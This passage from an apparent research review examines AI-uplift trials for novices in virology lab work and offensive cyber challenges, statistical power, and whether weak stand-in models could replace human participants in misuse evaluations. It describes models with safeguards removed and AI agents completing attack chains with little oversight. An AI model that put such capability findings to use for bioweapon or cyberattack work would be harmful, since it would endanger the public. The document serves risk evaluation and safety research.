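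Novices with models also beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but that comparison has several problems. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average. The models had to find the key paper by themselves, and did. The instructions for people accidentally left out a section worth three of the ten marks in the final part, so the researchers scored people on the other seven.

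### Why novices got less from the models than the models could do

Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices relied on the models too little. Among participants with models, 83.1% mentioned checking what a model had told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Scale Labs concludes more broadly that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do.

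A beginner who checks one source against another may not be able to tell which is right, even though checking is normally good practice. One participant found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a single answer option and looked for outside evidence to settle it, whereas a virologist might have known the answer immediately. The link between deference and higher scores doesn't prove that more deference would have helped. People may have deferred most when the models agreed with one another, and the models were probably right more often on those questions.

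Small doubts about a model's answers could lower novices' scores substantially, because VCT, HPCT and MBCT ask participants to select every correct option and the main score requires a complete match. If a model judged all five options in a question correctly and a novice had a 10% chance of wrongly changing each one, the novice would keep only 59% of the model's correct answers (0.9^5). That would reduce the models' 49.2% on MBCT to 29%, close to what novices scored. Zhang and colleagues also measured partial credit, and participants with models still did better than the control condition, but the comparison with models alone uses complete matches.

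Part of the gap also comes from comparing novices with the best model, since nobody told them which one that was. A novice who picked a model at random and copied its answer would, on average, get the models' mean score, and the novices did about that well on HPCT. The researchers logged every message except those in Google's Deep Research feature. They could therefore compare each participant with the models that person used, which would show how much of the gap came from choosing a weaker model.

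Participants in the medical trial lost information when they described their symptoms. The biology participants probably lost less at that stage, because they could copy in the whole question and 80.5% of those with models asked for a direct answer at least once. The way they asked still mattered, since one participant noticed that models gave a different answer when given the answer choices as well as the question. The same participant complained that a model looked for the best answer instead of finding all the correct ones.

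Limited effort may also explain some of the gap. The ten people who answered the exam-style questions earned $28 an hour and could stop early if they felt stuck. On most task sets, the scores of participants with models rose as they kept working, while control scores barely changed. A determined attacker might work for longer and close some of the gap.

Novices also didn't know when they were right, and more time would not necessarily solve that problem. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were correct about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control condition. The models somewhat improved people's judgement of their own answers, but someone acting on the answers they felt sure of would still have been wrong more than half the time.

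### What a stand-in would have added

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models did alone and how well novices did with them, but not how well a weak helpful-only model would have done with the same help. Developers can easily measure how well models do alone, but they need to know how well novices do with them to judge the risk from novices. A benchmark like the one Brown and colleagues built would measure how well a weak helpful-only model does with that help.

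The existing results show what would happen with a very obedient stand-in. Let s be the score of the strong model alone. Suppose the stand-in's unaided score matches the novices' (m0 = h0) and, when it has help, it simply copies the strong model's answer (m1 = s). The error in its estimate of human uplift is then

(m1 − h1) − (m0 − h0) = s − h1

which is the last column of the table above. The stand-in would overestimate human uplift by 24 points on MBCT and 18 on LAB-Bench, get it almost exactly right on HPCT if it copied an average model, and underestimate it by 7 on HLE. The small HLE sample makes the underestimate doubtful, but the errors on the other sets are enough to show that one correction would not work for all of them.

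A real stand-in might not copy its helper's answers, and the helper's refusals could leave it without an answer, as often happened to Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5. On this study's tasks, a stand-in with help could score close to the novices, close to the strong model or below both. If its score with help were close to the strong model's on every set, the stand-in would be pointless, since an evaluator could learn the same thing by testing the strong model alone. If it scored close to the novices across the sets, both with and without help, evaluators would have their first good evidence that a model can substitute for novices on tasks relevant to misuse.

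This test would cost little compared with recruiting people. The six exam-style sets contain 206 questions, and the researchers already have the answers and the human scores. They would need to run several stand-ins, giving each a search tool in both conditions and the same choice of models that the novices had.

Researchers could give a weak model the logged conversation between a novice and a strong model, without the novice's final answer, and ask the weak model to answer instead. If it did better than the novice, the conversation must have contained useful information that the novice failed to use. If it did equally badly, the novice may have asked the wrong questions, or the strong model may have given poor advice. Final scores can't distinguish these cases, and a developer building a realistic stand-in would need to know which of them to imitate.

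The importance of a model's score on its own also depends on the attacker's task. On a written task, a novice can copy the model's answer, and one who learns to do so will approach the model's score. Physical work can't be completed by copying an answer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant gain from models in completing a laboratory workflow. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, describes an intermediate case: a novice designs an experiment with a model's help, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. Gains on written tasks would matter much more in that case, but the commentary says researchers still need to test it.

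### Developers' planning trials

Developers have also run trials on planning an attack, including one that Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside companies supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

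Because the model was helpful-only, refusals could not hold participants back as they might have in Zhang and colleagues' study. The task was also closer to what an attacker would do, since participants had to decide which questions to ask. But each group had only nine people. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. Zhang and colleagues also had few participants, but each of the ten who took the exam-style sets answered many questions, which gave more information per person.

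Rubric scores are also harder to interpret than correct answers. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that in its earlier trials, novices with Claude did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A model that raises a plan's score from 30% to 60% may not have raised the plan's chance of working if an essential step is still missing.

The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had run its own biology trial in January 2024. Anthropic's 2026 trial for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, used PhD-level biologists, so it can't provide the missing data on beginners.

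A planning trial could still provide all the scores needed to test a stand-in. Graders who don't know where a plan came from could mark plans by novices with and without Claude, by Claude alone, and by a weak model with and without Claude's help. The extra plans would take little time to produce, but the graders would have to read them. They would also need to avoid favouring polished writing, because Zhang and colleagues found that participants with models wrote longer, more step-by-step answers that were slightly less clear. If the rubric rewards plans for looking thorough, both the model and the stand-in could get credit for steps that would not work.

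## The laboratory trial with 153 novices

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested the practical work directly in the trial that Luca Righetti helped run. The trial put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The trial found no significant gain from the models, but so few people in either group completed the main tasks that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

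### Eight weeks without a teacher

Earlier laboratory studies of this kind were short or had ten participants or fewer, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reported the trial in February 2026. About 81% of the trial's participants were undergraduates. None could have more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, compared with 100 for the general population. Participants with higher scores did better at growing cells, so a more typical group might have had less success.

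Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, because together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, work out the equipment and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

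All participants had four hours of training in using models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

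The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who had used models. Participants handed in samples under code names, and the staff who assessed them did not know which group the samples came from. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the standard for producing the virus to a level that their own staff could reach with the materials supplied. They were still blinded at that point, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one group.

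### What the two groups completed

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
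|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | +4 points | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +14 points | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −3 points | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | +6 points | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 points | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of those with models and 62.5% of those without succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone, because having a model could have affected who kept attending. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely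 that one difference looks significant by chance.

The AI models seem to have helped people get further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For each step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the group with models completed it. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones, so the steps are not independent results. A statistical model of how far each person got, which accounts for this, put the probability that AI models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

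### Statistical power when success is rare

Only nine people succeeded in total, so different outcomes for a few people could have reversed the result. If two more people with models had succeeded and two fewer without, the ratio would have been about 2.0 instead of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered novices' chance of success, for instance by giving them bad advice, or more than doubled it.

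The researchers had expected the workflow to be much easier than it was. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Their estimate of how many people in the internet group would succeed at growing cells was close to the result. But only 18% of that group assembled the DNA, compared with the 58.5% they expected, and only 12% produced the virus, compared with the 42% they expected.

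The internet group's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the researchers calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. By the usual approximation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require about 440 people per group, nearly six times the actual group size.

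The endpoint makes this problem hard to avoid. Active Site required success at all three core tasks because someone who fails at any of them cannot make a virus, but this leaves very few successes to count. Results on individual tasks give more statistical information but are a weaker measure of the danger.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, in which each task's estimate draws on the others and some participants can be more skilled overall. They estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

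These results are probably best read as showing a modest benefit. The pooled estimate uses much more of the data than the primary endpoint, but the researchers turned to it because so few people had finished, and it generalises to a "typical" task from only five tasks. Even so, all of these intervals lie far from a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety.

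### What the virology test and the forecasters suggested

Tests of models alone had suggested that novices would gain more than they did. According to METR's post on the trial, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists answering questions in their own specialities on the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants could use o3, and the researchers had picked the three developers' models partly because of their scores on this test.

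The two results are compatible. The virology test measures whether a model can answer a question that an expert has written in technical language, while novices in the laboratory had to notice and describe the problem themselves. Written tests with people had also found large gains, but those participants started with a complete question.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out to check whether those who knew about these test scores still predicted a small effect. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. The ratios are calculated from the medians.

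| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, although the groups were small. Their forecast for the internet group was more than four times too high, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But the ratio of their two forecasts is close to the pooled estimate from the trial, so they may have misjudged novices more than they misjudged the models. An evaluator who uses experts' estimates of beginners' performance to set a stand-in's baseline could make the same mistake.

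The results changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results. Of those, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

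### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

*From Protocol to Pipette* concludes from this trial and the one with written tasks that the knowledge barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Some readers went further and took the laboratory trial as proof that laboratory skill can't be learned from text. A later study of the participants' notebooks and conversations complicates both conclusions, because many participants failed at a step that involved no laboratory work.

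Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people who had models and requested materials, 56 were recorded as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people then completed the task, so most appeared to have failed in the lab.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 started the bench work with a plan that could succeed. The 12 who finished are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

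The models were at least partly responsible, because they often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The older models were also much worse than the 2026 models at handling badly written requests.

Better advice could have doubled the share of the group that completed the task, from 16% to 32%. About 25 people would have completed it if all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded as often as the 29 did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. It also leaves out the internet group, whose members requested the correct materials about as often by the trial's original count. Measuring how much the bad advice reduced uplift would require checking that group's notebooks in the same way.

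A text-only stand-in could have attempted this step. An evaluator could give a weak model the same pieces, let it consult a strong model and score its choice automatically. With a strong model from mid-2025, the stand-in might well have received the same wrong advice, which would have given the evaluator some warning that novices would gain little. But a stand-in that pasted in all the necessary information would probably have got better advice than the participants did. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their results on a test of similar DNA tasks, so general benchmark scores were not enough to reveal the problem.

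### What a text-only stand-in cannot represent

Much of the work in the trial could not be done in text. About a fifth of participants never met the standard for measuring liquids, which was only the warm-up task. So few met it at first that the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on on the second day. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was eight in the internet group and five in the group with models. In a written test, a stand-in can complete this step just by writing that it measures out the liquid.

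Participants also had to notice their own mistakes, for example by judging from a cell's appearance whether it was healthy. The models in the trial could interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded one. Those who uploaded more photographs were not measurably better at growing cells, so the photographs may not have solved the problem.

Developers have begun to test models on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks built on such data, because charts and images selected for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. An evaluator could give a stand-in similar material, such as photographs from a trial, and see whether it recognises that it needs help. This would represent what a novice sees better than a written question does, but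 it would still leave out the novice's manual skill.

Deciding what to do after an experiment is difficult even for current models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is a company's test, unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench, in which AI agents received the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and had to propose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply that hint without thinking about it, but a beginner probably couldn't. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, but they suggest that results still depend on what the person contributes.

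A stand-in also doesn't drop out, whereas 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. This makes it more persistent than the average participant, but not necessarily more than an attacker. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, while someone intent on mass murder might continue for years.

People who continued could learn from their failures. Half of the group with models had succeeded at growing cells after about 31 days, and half of the internet group after about 45. An evaluator could give a stand-in notes from its earlier attempts to imitate some of this learning, but notes can't improve manual skill or replace watching someone else do the work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

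Finally, people decide for themselves when to ask a model. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and heavier users were not measurably better at growing cells. People with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Brown and colleagues fixed the number of times their weak model could consult the strong one, so their benchmark can't measure what happens when users stop asking out of disappointment or ask too much because they trust the model.

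#### How physical work changes the estimate

Suppose that help from a model raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 30% to 90%, and that a fifth of those with a workable plan succeed in the lab with or without the model. Success on the whole task then rises from 6% to 18%. A stand-in that matched novices perfectly on planning would show an uplift of 60 percentage points, while the uplift on the whole task is 12.

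The ratio is 3 in both cases because the chance of success at the bench cancels out. So an evaluator who can test only the written part of a task might still estimate relative uplift without knowing how skilled novices are at the bench. This works only if help from a model doesn't also change the chance of success at the bench. In the trial it may well have, since participants could ask a model about a failed attempt before starting the next one. The evaluator would also need to measure bench success separately to turn the ratio into a probability that an attack succeeds.

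### Whether to study novices or experts

Some critics argue that trials with novices study the wrong people, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, and so should benefit first when models improve. By the time a novice can finish the workflow with help, people with partial training may have been using the same help for months or years, so a developer that waits for evidence of novice uplift would get its warning late. Past cases give some support to this view. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

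The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would try to cause a pandemic. That gives about 300 potential attackers without a doctorate in biology and 0.2 with one. An expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk.

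Experts can have an advantage of that size if novices have almost no chance of success, but not if novices have a 5% chance, since nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. The argument about numbers therefore depends on novices' absolute success rate, which is a reason to keep running trials with them. The argument also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack, and there is little evidence for that.

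Novices are also easier to study. The researchers could recruit people with no more than two weeks of experience and treat them as roughly comparable. Experts vary more, since the term covers both a postdoctoral researcher with three years in a laboratory and a professor with twenty. Researchers could compare each expert's performance on two similar tasks, one done with a model and one without, but anything the expert learns from the first task may carry over to the second.

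Righetti acknowledges in METR's post that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Such trials might also find smaller gains in the laboratory than on paper. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

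Like a trial with novices, a benchmark with a weak stand-in can't show what a model adds for experts, which matters if they are the more urgent concern. A more capable stand-in might represent people with partial training, if evaluators checked its performance against theirs.

### Evidence on newer models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. The mid-2025 results remain the best direct evidence, although the models in that trial are now well behind current ones.

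Parry and colleagues asked forecasters who had seen the 2025 results what a repeat of the trial would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues, however, think newer models could produce greater uplift because they make fewer mistakes and handle poor requests better. They base this on the models' answers, and nobody has yet observed novices acting on the better answers.

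Righetti writes that most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, so adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited participants. When developers need constant evidence, he suggests, researchers could keep recruiting and observe new participants as models come out. He also recommends recording predictions in advance, as the forecasters did, so that a surprising result is harder to dismiss as what everyone expected.

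He thinks some trials can acceptably finish after a model's release, but only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Developers can't tighten the safeguards on a model once they have published its weights. Even for other models, he wants safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since the filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build.

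METR's post also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do outside them. Users may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. The results of an eight-week trial therefore depend on how its participants used the model that summer, as well as on the model itself.

Righetti thinks the 2025 baseline would make a future gain of, say, 15 percentage points easier to interpret. By the usual approximation, a repeat trial of the same size would have about an 85% chance of detecting a gain that large. If success rose only from 6.6% to the 7% that forecasters expect, the trial would be hardly more likely to show a significant benefit than if the models had no effect.

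## The cyber trial with 157 participants and the later test of AI agents

A person has to do the bench work in a biology laboratory, but a computer attack consists mostly of commands, which a model with access to a computer can run itself. RAND has conducted two studies using the same cybersecurity challenges. In the first, people did the work, and half of them could ask a model for help. In the second, an AI agent did nearly everything.

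### Eight hours with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the first study to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran the randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026).

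The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant proves success by recovering a piece of hidden text, the flag. They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Three were attack chains, meaning that participants had to complete a series of linked steps. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group had no AI. Participants had eight hours.

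The estimated uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real gain of 18 percentage points. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If 20% of those without AI and 38% of those with it finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be roughly −2 to 38 points, and the trial would have had little more than a 40% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Showing that novices gained more than technical participants is even harder. On similar assumptions, the 13-point gap between their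 gains would be smaller than its standard error. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for higher uplift among novices limited, which seems right.

As in the biology trial, too few people finished the harder chains to show whether AI helped.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, report a similar effect in a single case. One of them, a computer science student with no hacking experience, spent almost a year attempting competition challenges with an AI agent. They conclude that the agent made starting easier by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. However, she had about six years of experience running computer systems, so she was not a typical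 beginner.

In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they cover only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make the measured speedup smaller than the true one.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. RAND's trial used safeguarded models, unlike the biology laboratory trial, so helpful-only versions might have helped participants more.

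### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published its second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in June 2026, four weeks after the first. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. An agent runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next, so nobody has to copy its suggestions into another window.

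Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had finished in eight hours. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and intervened only a little, to get around hung processes.

No novices took part in the study, despite its title. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The simple prompts support that inference, but the researchers had run the earlier trial and knew the challenges, so they could probably tell a hung process from a slow one more easily than a beginner could.

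In at least one run, the researchers also saw a model use the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. This shows the risk of leaving a system half repaired after an attack, but it makes that run a poor comparison with people who started from nothing.

An agent may also be able to solve a challenge without solving it reliably. If it succeeds in one run out of three, a novice who runs it once will usually fail.

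### Three changes at once

Between the two studies, the models got newer, an agent replaced the chatbot, and the person went from doing most of the work to doing almost none of it. Any of these could have raised the success rate. RAND tested only two of the six possible combinations:

| Arrangement | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chatbot | First study | Not tested |
| Novice with an agent | Not tested | Not tested |
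| Agent with minimal oversight | Not tested | Second study |

Each study differs from the other in all three respects, so subtracting one result from the other gives only the combined effect.

Models improved in the meantime. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the models of April 2026 could handle tasks about three times as long as those of August 2025, and some newer models have exceeded the trend. But AISI measured models working on their own, and a person who has to describe the problem to a chatbot and type in its suggestions may benefit much less from the same improvement.

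There may be no single answer to how much each change contributed, because a better model can matter more inside a better agent. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran all twelve combinations of four agents and three Claude models on the same 17 challenges. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
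|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Cybench agent with Haiku 3.5 solved one challenge, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved eleven. Upgrading either the model or the agent alone added two challenges, and the other six were solved only when both were upgraded. Whichever upgrade is made first therefore adds two challenges, and the second adds eight.

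The same table suggests that RAND's participants could have had much more help in 2025 than the chatbots gave them. Opus 4.1 was one of the models in the trial, and with Claude Code it solved eight of these 17 challenges without human help. The competition's challenges were different from RAND's, so this result doesn't show how many of RAND's attack chains Opus 4.1 would have completed.

#### What a better design would look like

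RAND could run Claude Code with Opus 4.1 on the original challenges, which would require no participants. Comparing the result with the 2026 run would show what the newer models added when an agent did the work.

Measuring how much the person contributes requires human participants. Researchers could randomly assign novices to a chatbot or an agent, each with an older or a newer model, keep a control group without AI, and also run each agent without a person. They would have to reset the targets between attempts and fix the token budget, because the budget can greatly affect performance. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete half of the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

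Such a trial could be small if agents help novices as much as RAND thinks. By the usual approximation, about ten people per group would be plenty to detect a rise in success from 10% to 80%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30%, which is closer to what a better chatbot might achieve, would take about 80 per group.

To help isolate the effect of the change in models, RAND could also put participants' questions from the first trial to newer models and grade the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar for the biology trial when they compared the accuracy of advice from mid-2025 and 2026 models. This works best for the first question in a conversation, since a better answer would have led the person to ask something else next.

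### Assisted people and autonomous agents in one competition

Tang and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison, because people and agents in their study used the same three models on the same new challenges. The study recruited 41 of the 95 competitors in a 24-hour university competition. More than half of the 41 had little or no knowledge of the subject. Participants used the models through CTFriend, an assistant the researchers had built to support people rather than to solve challenges automatically.

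Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after looking at them. An expert who reviewed some of the conversations thought the person had become little more than a link between the model and the computer.

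Handing over the task this way often failed. Participants with little experience of using AI succeeded in 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 62% for those with more experience. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. People new to using AI received 91% of the refusals.

Agents did much better. The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code with the same model would have placed third. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's poor prompts were the main bottleneck, which agents avoid by writing their own prompts.

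The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The agents could also run commands directly and install tools as needed, so part of their lead may come from better access to the computer. Removing the person was not enough on its own, since the Cybench agent with Sonnet 4.5 solved only three challenges. People who were good with AI may also have been better at puzzles in general.

The ranking also has problems. The second-place agent was the best of twelve combinations, and agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. Fewer than half of the competitors were in the study, so some human teams on the scoreboard hadn't used CTFriend. Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the experiment can't measure uplift either.

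#### What a skilled person added

The developers of the proprietary agent later worked with it on the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. On one challenge, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that its environment couldn't display. A person told it to try another approach, supplied a file it had been unable to download, and later suggested that it look at more of the code.

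Those interventions were small, but the people who made them knew the agent well, and one had experience with that type of challenge. A beginner might not have realised that the agent was stuck. It's also unclear how many of the five the agent would have solved on another attempt without hints.

A few beginners did add something. One participant with no knowledge of the field kept asking the assistant to explain things, used what they learned in later requests, and finished second among the people with no experience. This participant said afterwards that their biggest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

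### Weak and strong teams at Hack The Box

Many more teams competed in NeuroGrid, a November 2025 competition run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions and sells cybersecurity training. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%.

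These figures seem to show that AI helps weaker attackers most, which would fit the larger gain among novices in RAND's trial. But the teams chose whether to use agents, and those that did may have been more able or more motivated. In the company's 2026 competition, teams with agents weren't spread evenly across the rankings. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 54 teams had accounts for agents, and 33 of them finished in the top 100. Hack The Box accepts that this doesn't show that the agents caused the high rankings.

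Comparing teams of similar rank doesn't solve the problem, because a team's rank depends on how much its agent helped. A low-ranked AI team could consist of experienced people whose agent worked badly. The top 5% result may also rest on very few teams, since 5% of 120 is six.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports, however, that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The best AI teams were several times faster than their human rivals. The weaker teams might have been slower partly because they solved harder challenges that they wouldn't have solved without AI.

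The company's executives concluded from the results that businesses need well-trained staff to supervise AI. The company sells such training, so its interpretation deserves more caution than its scores. The best human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team completed 32, but those results are from November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### When a novice can hand over the whole task

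Let d be the share of novices who manage to give the whole task to an agent, s the agent's success rate when it works alone, and r the success rate of the other novices. The success rate of novices with AI is then

h1 = d·s + (1 − d)·r

If s is 90% and r is 5%, novices succeed about 86% of the time when d is 95%, but only 39% of the time when d is 40%. As d approaches 1, h1 approaches s, so when d is close to 1, an evaluator can estimate how novices would do with the model by testing the model alone.

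In that case, a separate stand-in adds little. For example, Brown and colleagues' stand-in for a beginner programmer would only have to pass the task to the stronger model, so its score with help would also be close to s.

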